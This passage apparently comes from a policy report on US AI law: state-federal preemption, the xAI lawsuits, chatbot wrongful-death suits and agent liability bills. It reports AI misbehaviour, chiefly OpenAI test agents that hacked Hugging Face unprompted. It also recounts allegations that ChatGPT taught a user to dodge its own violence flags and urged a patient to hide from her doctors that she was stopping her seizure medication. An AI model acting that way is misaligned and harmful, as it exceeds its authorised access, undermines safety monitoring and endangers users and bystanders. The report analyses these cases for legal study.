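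Under the order, states with onerous AI laws could also lose their share of what remained in a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Mondaq put the sum at stake at about $21 billion. Brian McGrail, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, argued that the threat would probably fail in court. He wrote that the broadband statute is about connecting places to the internet and never mentions AI, and that courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance (Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026)). McGrail is a partisan in this dispute, but his point about the statute is strong. Even so, a state that needs the money may prefer changing its law to spending years in litigation.

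The administration has also applied pressure informally. In February 2026 the White House sent a memo opposing a Utah bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, that would have required safety plans from large frontier developers. In the memo, the White House called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026).

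Two agencies were supposed to provide the legal basis for preemption. One of them, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the FCC's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

The other agency, the Federal Trade Commission, had to explain when state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. It published a proposed statement on July 1, 2026. The FTC argued that a company may be deceiving its customers if it quietly skews its model's answers to satisfy a state law, and that obeying the state is no defence. Moriarty found that the statement made no meaningful argument for preemption. A company could also comply with both laws by telling its customers what it had changed and why.

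Congress returned to the subject with the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave alone laws on how people use or deploy them. Saxena adds that general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would also survive. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

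This was a better offer to the states than the 2025 moratorium, which included no federal safety duties to replace the laws it froze. It still met strong resistance, including an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. According to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, her planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could still set stricter rules.

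### What the courts have decided

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the main lawsuits, against three different kinds of state law.

In California, xAI challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in early March 2026. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on generalities and had not shown what set its datasets apart from its competitors', according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which weakened xAI's case. The judge also thought the law probably complied with the First Amendment because it gave consumers information for choosing between products. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision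 by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over the original AI Act. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, denied equal protection and regulated activity outside Colorado, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promoted diversity.

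xAI and Colorado then agreed to a pause, which the judge approved without deciding whether the state's law was constitutional. Some headlines wrongly reported that a federal court had blocked the law. Colorado promised not to enforce it until after a ruling on an injunction, and xAI promised not to seek an injunction until the state had finished its rules or replaced the law. The agreement also covers the replacement law, which both xAI and the Justice Department are expected to challenge, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*.

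The third case concerns a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI called the ban an overbroad restriction on speech, and the Justice Department supported the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on September 4. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, but did not discuss whether its free speech argument was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). That temporary hold was the companies' clearest win.

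None of these rulings holds that federal law preempts a state AI law, or that a state AI law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. xAI raised the second argument in Colorado, but the pause came before any judge considered it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department's complaint there did not mention effects on other states. This omission is surprising because interstate commerce was the first ground the attorney general's memo gave the task force.

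States have been slower to sue over the executive order. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to do so before Trump signed it. In June 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) still described only threats to sue. A state would have a much stronger claim to standing once the Commerce Department had refused it money because of an AI law.

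### Would SB 53's reporting duty survive?

Suppose that on June 1, 2028, a developer in San Francisco discovers that it has lost control of a model and that the model has injured someone. Under SB 53, the company must tell California's Office of Emergency Services by June 16. If anyone is still in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Federal law as of December 2026 would almost certainly not override the state duty to report AI accidents to an emergency office. No federal statute covers such reports, and the White House accord is voluntary. The FTC's theory doesn't apply either, because reporting an accident does not change a model's answers.

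A challenge to SB 53 under the dormant Commerce Clause would probably fail. The law treats developers in Texas and California the same, and writing a report costs a large company very little. A developer's best argument would be that California cannot demand information about a test that took place entirely in another state. That is unlikely to be enough by itself after National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law despite its effects on out-of-state producers.

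The House version of the 2025 moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing the duty for ten years. Under the Senate version, California could have kept enforcing it by turning down the broadband money.

The June 2026 draft is harder to apply. If the model escaped during an internal test, the company could argue that the duty regulates development. If customers were already using the model, California could argue that it regulates use. But Trahan's office clearly expected the draft to replace SB 53, so the company would probably report to the federal government instead of California. The freeze would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

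Under Trahan's revision, a court would have to compare the two laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced allows 72 hours for a report, so the federal deadline would be June 4, well before California's. The bill also covers losses of control that hurt nobody, whereas SB 53 covers only those that cause death or injury. SB 53's reporting duty is therefore weaker on both points and would probably be preempted. The Illinois duty, which also allows 72 hours, might not be. If courts had to compare whole laws instead of single duties, the outcome would be much harder to predict.

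Congress might also pass a safety law without mentioning state laws. A company could then claim field preemption, and if it won, California could not enforce its own safety duty, even one that matched the federal duty word for word. But a statute that let state attorneys general help enforce it, as the FRONTIER Act does, would be poor evidence that Congress wanted the states out of the field.

A claim of conflict preemption would also be weak, because the company could send both reports by June 4. SB 53 makes a conflict less likely by letting California's emergency office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state requirement. The company would have a better case if Congress required companies to keep incident reports secret from everyone except federal officials.

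### One national rule or state experiments?

The administration's main argument is that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups. That was a fair criticism of Colorado's original law, which covered many ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. It is much less convincing against the frontier laws, because their most expensive duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

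The frontier laws are also similar so far. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and require much the same documents. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a single governance framework for all three laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The patchwork could become a problem later if Illinois auditors, evaluators certified in California and federally licensed verifiers all examined the same model by different methods. TechNet, an industry group, already objects that the Illinois audits will involve highly subjective judgments (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)).

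A better argument for a national rule is that a few states are in effect governing everyone else. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's population, but their laws apply to any major developer whose models people there can use, and voters in a state like Ohio have no say in them. A dangerous model also threatens people in every state, and the federal government has intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that no state agency can match.

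The states' best reply is that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, said he would accept a national framework from Congress but that states should be free to protect people until there is one. States have also learned from each other. Illinois borrowed from California and New York and added yearly audits. Colorado had a law that many people thought unworkable and rewrote it before it applied to anyone. A mistake in a federal statute would affect the whole country, and correcting it would usually take 60 votes in the Senate.

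Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". His objection is strongest against a long freeze on state laws, because nobody knows which safeguards frontier models will need three years from now. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem. Companies would still face some duplication, but that seems a small drawback while the methods for testing these models are so immature.

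The November 2026 elections made it less likely that states will hold back on AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 30 governors and have taken full control of six more state governments. New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's replacement law and the first Illinois duties take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.

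## When is an AI company liable for harm its system causes?

State officials enforce California's and New York's frontier AI laws. People hurt by an AI system rely mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made state rules on who must pay for an injury. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee in September 2026 that these old rules are "flexible and adaptable enough" for new technology, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

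As of early December 2026, no injury suit over a chatbot appears to have produced a jury verdict or an appellate ruling on liability. Juries have, however, decided cases about driving software. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. That verdict may be of limited help in predicting chatbot cases, because a car is plainly a product and chatbot makers dispute that their systems are.

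### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove four things:

- **Duty.** The company had a legal obligation to take care to avoid this kind of harm to this kind of person.
- **Breach.** It was less careful than a reasonable company would have been.
- **Causation.** The carelessness led to the injury, and the link was not too remote.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

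Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while unattended. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users, and its developer leaves out a feature that would interrupt conversations in which someone keeps returning to suicide and connect the person to a crisis line. The feature would cut each user's chance of dying in a given year by one in 20 million, saving 10 lives a year. At $10 million a life, the expected annual loss from leaving it out is $100 million. The feature would cost $40 million a year, including the losses to users in no danger whom it interrupts by mistake. Because that is less than the expected loss, leaving the feature out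 was negligent. If it would save only three lives a year, the expected loss would be $30 million, and the developer was entitled to leave it out.

Nobody has reliable figures like these, and juries usually hear only that a company must be reasonably careful. Plaintiffs therefore try to show that a safeguard would have been cheap because the company had already built something similar. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but it is probably easier to recognise a request for a copyrighted song than to distinguish a user in danger from one writing a novel.

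Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. A California plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps a family suing a company that holds most of the evidence. A product can also be defective if it lacks a warning about a risk the maker knew of or could have discovered.

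### Is a chatbot a product?

Typical products are things people can touch, such as cars and chairs. Courts have generally refused to extend strict liability to ideas and words. When families blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* or violent video games for deaths, judges rejected the product claims because the harm came from the content.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first major test of liability for harm caused by chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with companion characters on Character.AI. That October, she sued the app's developer, the developer's founders and Google in a Florida federal court. The developer argued that its app was a service rather than a product. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

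Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, but not her claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design faults included failing to check users' ages, giving the characters human mannerisms, and offering no way to exclude indecent content. A Florida state judge had earlier taken the same approach to Lyft's app, which allegedly distracted a driver before a crash. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a company may decide in advance that a character should seem human, but users experience that decision only through the character's sentences.

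The ruling also matters to companies that supply models. Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and computing infrastructure the app depended on. Conway allowed her to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping Character.AI. If other judges agree, a frontier developer could face claims over an app that another company built on its model.

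Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. No appellate court reviewed her reasoning. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

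Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats it as unsettled whether an AI system is a product. That is true of the law generally, though Conway did decide the question for the purposes of the motion. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Goldman also thought such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

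OpenAI now makes the same argument as Character.AI, calling ChatGPT a "software based service" (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In October 2026 it told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026), so a second Florida ruling may come soon. If OpenAI wins on this point, plaintiffs there can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that the company was careless.

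### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that Adam had confided in ChatGPT for months and that it had offered to help him write a farewell letter.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It argued that if the tragedy had any cause, it was his "unauthorized, unintended, and improper use" of the chatbot (News, *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man*, 2025). The company's terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm and warn them not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of information. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Edelson replied that the company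 was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work.

The misuse defence is weak if the misuse was foreseeable. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might recommend a helpline at first but later stop doing so. The admission helps the Raines show that the company knew of the danger, but it does not prove that a better safeguard would have saved Adam. A jury might see the 100 referrals as evidence of care, or as evidence that ChatGPT detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation.

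Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide. In California, a company's conduct need only have been a substantial factor in the death, not the only cause, and a jury can reduce the damages to reflect other people's share of the fault.

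On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage their shared evidence and legal questions. Later accounts give the number of cases as 12. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. The order did not address whether the claims were valid.

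The ChatGPT lawsuits involve more adults than the attention to teenagers suggests. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of the suits. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involved minors. Survivors who claim psychological harm may have trouble proving a loss that the law compensates. Mondaq cites a December 2025 ruling, not binding on California courts, in which a federal judge in New York dismissed claims of gambling addiction because that state's product liability law required physical injury.

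More families have sued since. Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Chat logs give courts an unusually full record of what the product did, but a word count like this cannot show whether ChatGPT or Mathias raised an idea first.

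Causation may be easier to prove when someone acted on specific advice. The parents of Sam Nelson, 19, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the combination of drugs that killed him. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned how she would come off her seizure medicine over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died two days after her last dose. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her family argues that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit but give less weight to refusing medical advice.

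OpenAI called both deaths heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a model it has since withdrawn. It also says ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Withdrawing the model protects future users but does not excuse an earlier defect. The statement about medical care would help OpenAI's defense more if the company could show that the user saw a clear warning and that the chatbot did not then contradict it.

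### Does a developer owe a duty to a user's victims?

American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crimes. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that when a patient threatens an identifiable person, a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

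People must also take care when their own conduct creates a foreseeable risk. Conway relied on such a rule in Garcia's case, because Character.AI had allegedly released an app whose dangers it knew about and could control. The third-party cases are therefore largely disputes over how to describe OpenAI's conduct. Victims argue that ChatGPT made a dangerous person more dangerous, while OpenAI would rather defend itself as a bystander that failed to stop a crime.

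Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and his estate alleges in federal court that the chatbot convinced him she was trying to kill him. OpenAI's terms of use should carry little weight against Adams' estate, since its claim does not depend on her having used ChatGPT.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the similar one in state court, but he refused on April 13, 2026. As Legal Newsline reported, he reasoned that encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm were not necessarily the same issue. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the ruling concerned only whether both cases could proceed, so it does not establish that OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

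The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are harder for the plaintiffs to win. One victim's family alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. If ChatGPT gave only facts that the gunman could easily have found elsewhere, the company has a good argument that it neither created the risk nor made the attack more likely. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 25 that the plaintiffs had amended their claims and OpenAI had again moved to dismiss them.

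On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content but had not told the police, and she opened a second account. The province is suing OpenAI alongside victims and their families, and alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement, according to *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* (Varona, 2026).

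OpenAI told the California federal court in November that it should not have to meet a psychotherapist's standard for warning the authorities, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. This argument is serious because a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or say things they don't mean. A broad duty to warn could send police to many harmless people's homes. But a court could impose a narrower duty that applied only once staff had reviewed an account and judged it dangerous.

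The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* if the second account's logs show that ChatGPT actively helped. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would not flag her again, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released with limited redactions, including the removal of instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had opposed the release, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US statute protecting electronic communications. Corley found these grounds insufficient and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs are due to become public on December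 8.

OpenAI has also tried to move British Columbia's case out of the United States. The province replied that the most important evidence, the logs and the company's internal reviews, is in the US (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

*Doe v. OpenAI* may have the strongest facts for establishing a duty, because the victim identified herself to the company. An anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and produced official-sounding psychological reports that he used to harass her. OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026.

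One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* sets out her argument that OpenAI should not have restored or continued his access. The analogy has some force because a company can switch off an account at any time, while someone who lends a car usually cannot get it back until the driver returns. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13 to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

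| Case | What judges had decided by early December 2026 | What remained undecided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; the app counted as a product as far as its design was concerned | Everything a trial would have settled, because the parties settled |
| Raine, Adams and the other coordinated California cases | One judge should manage them together | Product status, causation and duty |
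| Soelberg's estate | The federal case can proceed alongside the state one | Liability |
| Florida State University shooting | No reported ruling on liability | OpenAI's motion to dismiss the amended claims |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | The chat logs must become public | OpenAI's pending motions and liability |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A temporary order locked the user's account | Liability |

### Who pays when an agent breaks in by itself?

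In all these cases a person was typing to the chatbot, but nobody asked OpenAI's test agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Rutherford (2026) reports in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, after four and a half days and more than 17,600 automated attacks. Rutherford cites a legal analysis that concluded existing law already settles who pays.

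Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Nelson's parents rely on this law, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). The law removes only that defense, so the victim of a break-in still has to prove a claim.

Negligence fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well. OpenAI chose to test hacking skills with some safeguards off, so it created the risk rather than merely failing to prevent it. The warnings its security systems gave on June 27 and July 5 would help show a breach of duty, and the agents' logs could show causation. The difficulty is damage, because courts often refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers may fall under that rule, and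 courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

Product liability is a poor fit because it covers products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally and had sold Hugging Face nothing. The claim would be stronger in the earlier example of an Ohio trucking firm whose agent deletes a hospital's surgery schedule, because the developer had sold that agent and strict liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. The patient whose condition worsened could claim for physical injury, but the hospital's $4 million in cancelled operations might still count as a purely financial loss. The patient and the hospital could also sue the trucking firm for negligence if it gave the agent more access than the job required.

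Agency law makes employers liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, but applying it to an AI company would require the AI system itself to have committed a tort. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that a system with no legal duties cannot breach one. LawAI proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own, which would remove this obstacle. Courts would then have to decide whether a wrong such as a computer break-in was part of the agent's work. An agent that steals a password to finish its assignment resembles an overzealous employee, and employers are often liable for what such employees do.

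The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue for their financial losses, but it is mainly aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Ohm warned that intent requirements written for human offenders could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. The statute also rules out civil suits over negligently designed software.

A court could avoid many of these problems by treating some AI work as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Anyone who carries out such an activity is liable for the harm it causes, even if they took every precaution. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying this rule to advanced AI. Applying it to ordinary chatbots would be hard to justify, because courts usually reserve the rule for uncommon activities and more than a billion people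 use AI. An internal test of hacking agents with safeguards off is a much better candidate, though even then a court might not extend the rule to financial losses.

### The liability bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Richard Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A business that uses an AI system would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the business could often leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

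Even under the bill, the Raines would still have to prove causation, and the Florida State plaintiffs would still have to answer the argument about factual information. Some of the bill imposes strict liability, but one provision makes a developer liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that causes harm, which is essentially a negligence standard.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the AI LEAD Act, together with another bill from Hawley, would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and that AI should be no different, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The comparison is fair for a chatbot sold to children but less helpful for a general-purpose model, which has too many possible uses for anyone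 to test them all. The AI company Bria endorsed the bill, as did the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, who would gain business from it. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

Hawley's other proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals directly with hacking. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it in early October 2026. It would extend the hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

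This would fill much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Developers would be liable for dangers they had "reason to know" about, which is a stricter standard than the "reckless" design Hawley described in his speeches. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas a company can have reason to know of a danger without noticing it. That is a common basis for damages but a harsh one for criminal punishment, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

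RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) called heavy penalties premature. It argued that they would discourage development during a race with China, and that the person who commits a crime should answer for it. On this view, making AI companies pay is like making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in its car. The analogy works only when a criminal directs the agent, because otherwise there is no criminal to blame. According to MeriTalk, Hawley counters that companies cannot describe their products as out of control and also disclaim responsibility for the damage.

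Ohm would go further than either bill and have Congress make AI developers strictly liable. This would spare victims a long fight over whether safeguards were reasonable, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same accident. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers two alternatives to ordinary tort suits over AI agents. Companies could earn immunity by accepting outside audits and disclosing more, or a fund could compensate victims without proof of fault, as the fund Congress created for vaccine injuries in 1986 does. An AI fund would pay a hospital much sooner than a lawsuit would, though Congress would first have to decide which losses qualify and which companies contribute.

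If the bills expire on January 3, the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring. Murphy will be in the Senate majority and can reintroduce the agent bill himself.

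## Do free speech law and Section 230 protect AI output?

An AI company sued over an injury can argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment bars any suit over its model's output, however serious the harm. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, even in suits between private parties, because a court uses government power when it awards damages. Congress can change Section 230 by passing a law, but it cannot change the First Amendment that way.

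The two defences are hard to combine because Section 230 works best if the output is somebody else's words, while the First Amendment is easiest to invoke if the output is the company's own.

### Whose words are they under Section 230?

Section 230, formally titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A company can therefore be a content provider for some of the material on its website and only a host for the rest. It usually counts as a content provider if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

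Take an imaginary dentist, Dr. Lund, and three answers from a chatbot:

- **It quotes a web page.** A reviewer has posted a false claim that Lund has a conviction for fraud, and the chatbot copies the sentence with a link. The reviewer provided the information, so Section 230 probably protects the chatbot's maker. A faithful paraphrase is probably safe too, since the falsehood is still the reviewer's.
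- **It summarises a page wrongly.** A newspaper reported that a jury acquitted Lund, but the chatbot writes that the jury convicted her. The newspaper supplied everything except the part that harms her, so the defence probably fails.
- **It composes advice.** A user with an infected tooth asks what to do, and the chatbot tells him to rinse with salt water and skip the dentist. Nobody else provided that answer, and the defence is at its weakest.

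The nearest precedent for the second answer is *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*. In that case, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over errors a company had allegedly introduced when processing public records (Villanueva 2026, *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*).

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that a false accusation found nowhere in a model's training text did not come from the people who wrote that text, even if the AI company replies that its model learned everything from them. German courts, which do not apply Section 230, have made a similar distinction. Courts in Munich and Aachen treated Google's AI answers as its own statements when the answers made connections found in no source, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate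 Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. In a trademark case, a Berlin court treated a Google AI summary that had repeated its sources accurately as a form of search result.

### What American judges have said

Justice Neil Gorsuch said in February 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated poetry and polemics, because they go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He was speaking during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. Mondaq cites the remark as a sign of trouble for AI companies, but it has no legal force. Gorsuch asked the lawyers to assume the point so that he could move on to recommendations, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

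*Bouck v. Meta* comes closer to a ruling on a generative model. Investors who lost money in a penny-stock scam sued Meta over the scammers' advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had written some of the false text. On March 24, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta was "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text". The same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers wrote.

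The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the judge held that if Meta had made the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing it under state law. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's Technology & Marketing Law Blog, calls this a familiar "switcheroo", in which the argument that overcomes Section 230 defeats the rest of the case.

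National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* sets out a reasonable objection to the March ruling. A court could regard a generative tool as neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and its output depends on what they type. But the neutral tools in earlier cases mostly helped users pass on their own messages, whereas Advantage+ Creative allegedly generated new ones.

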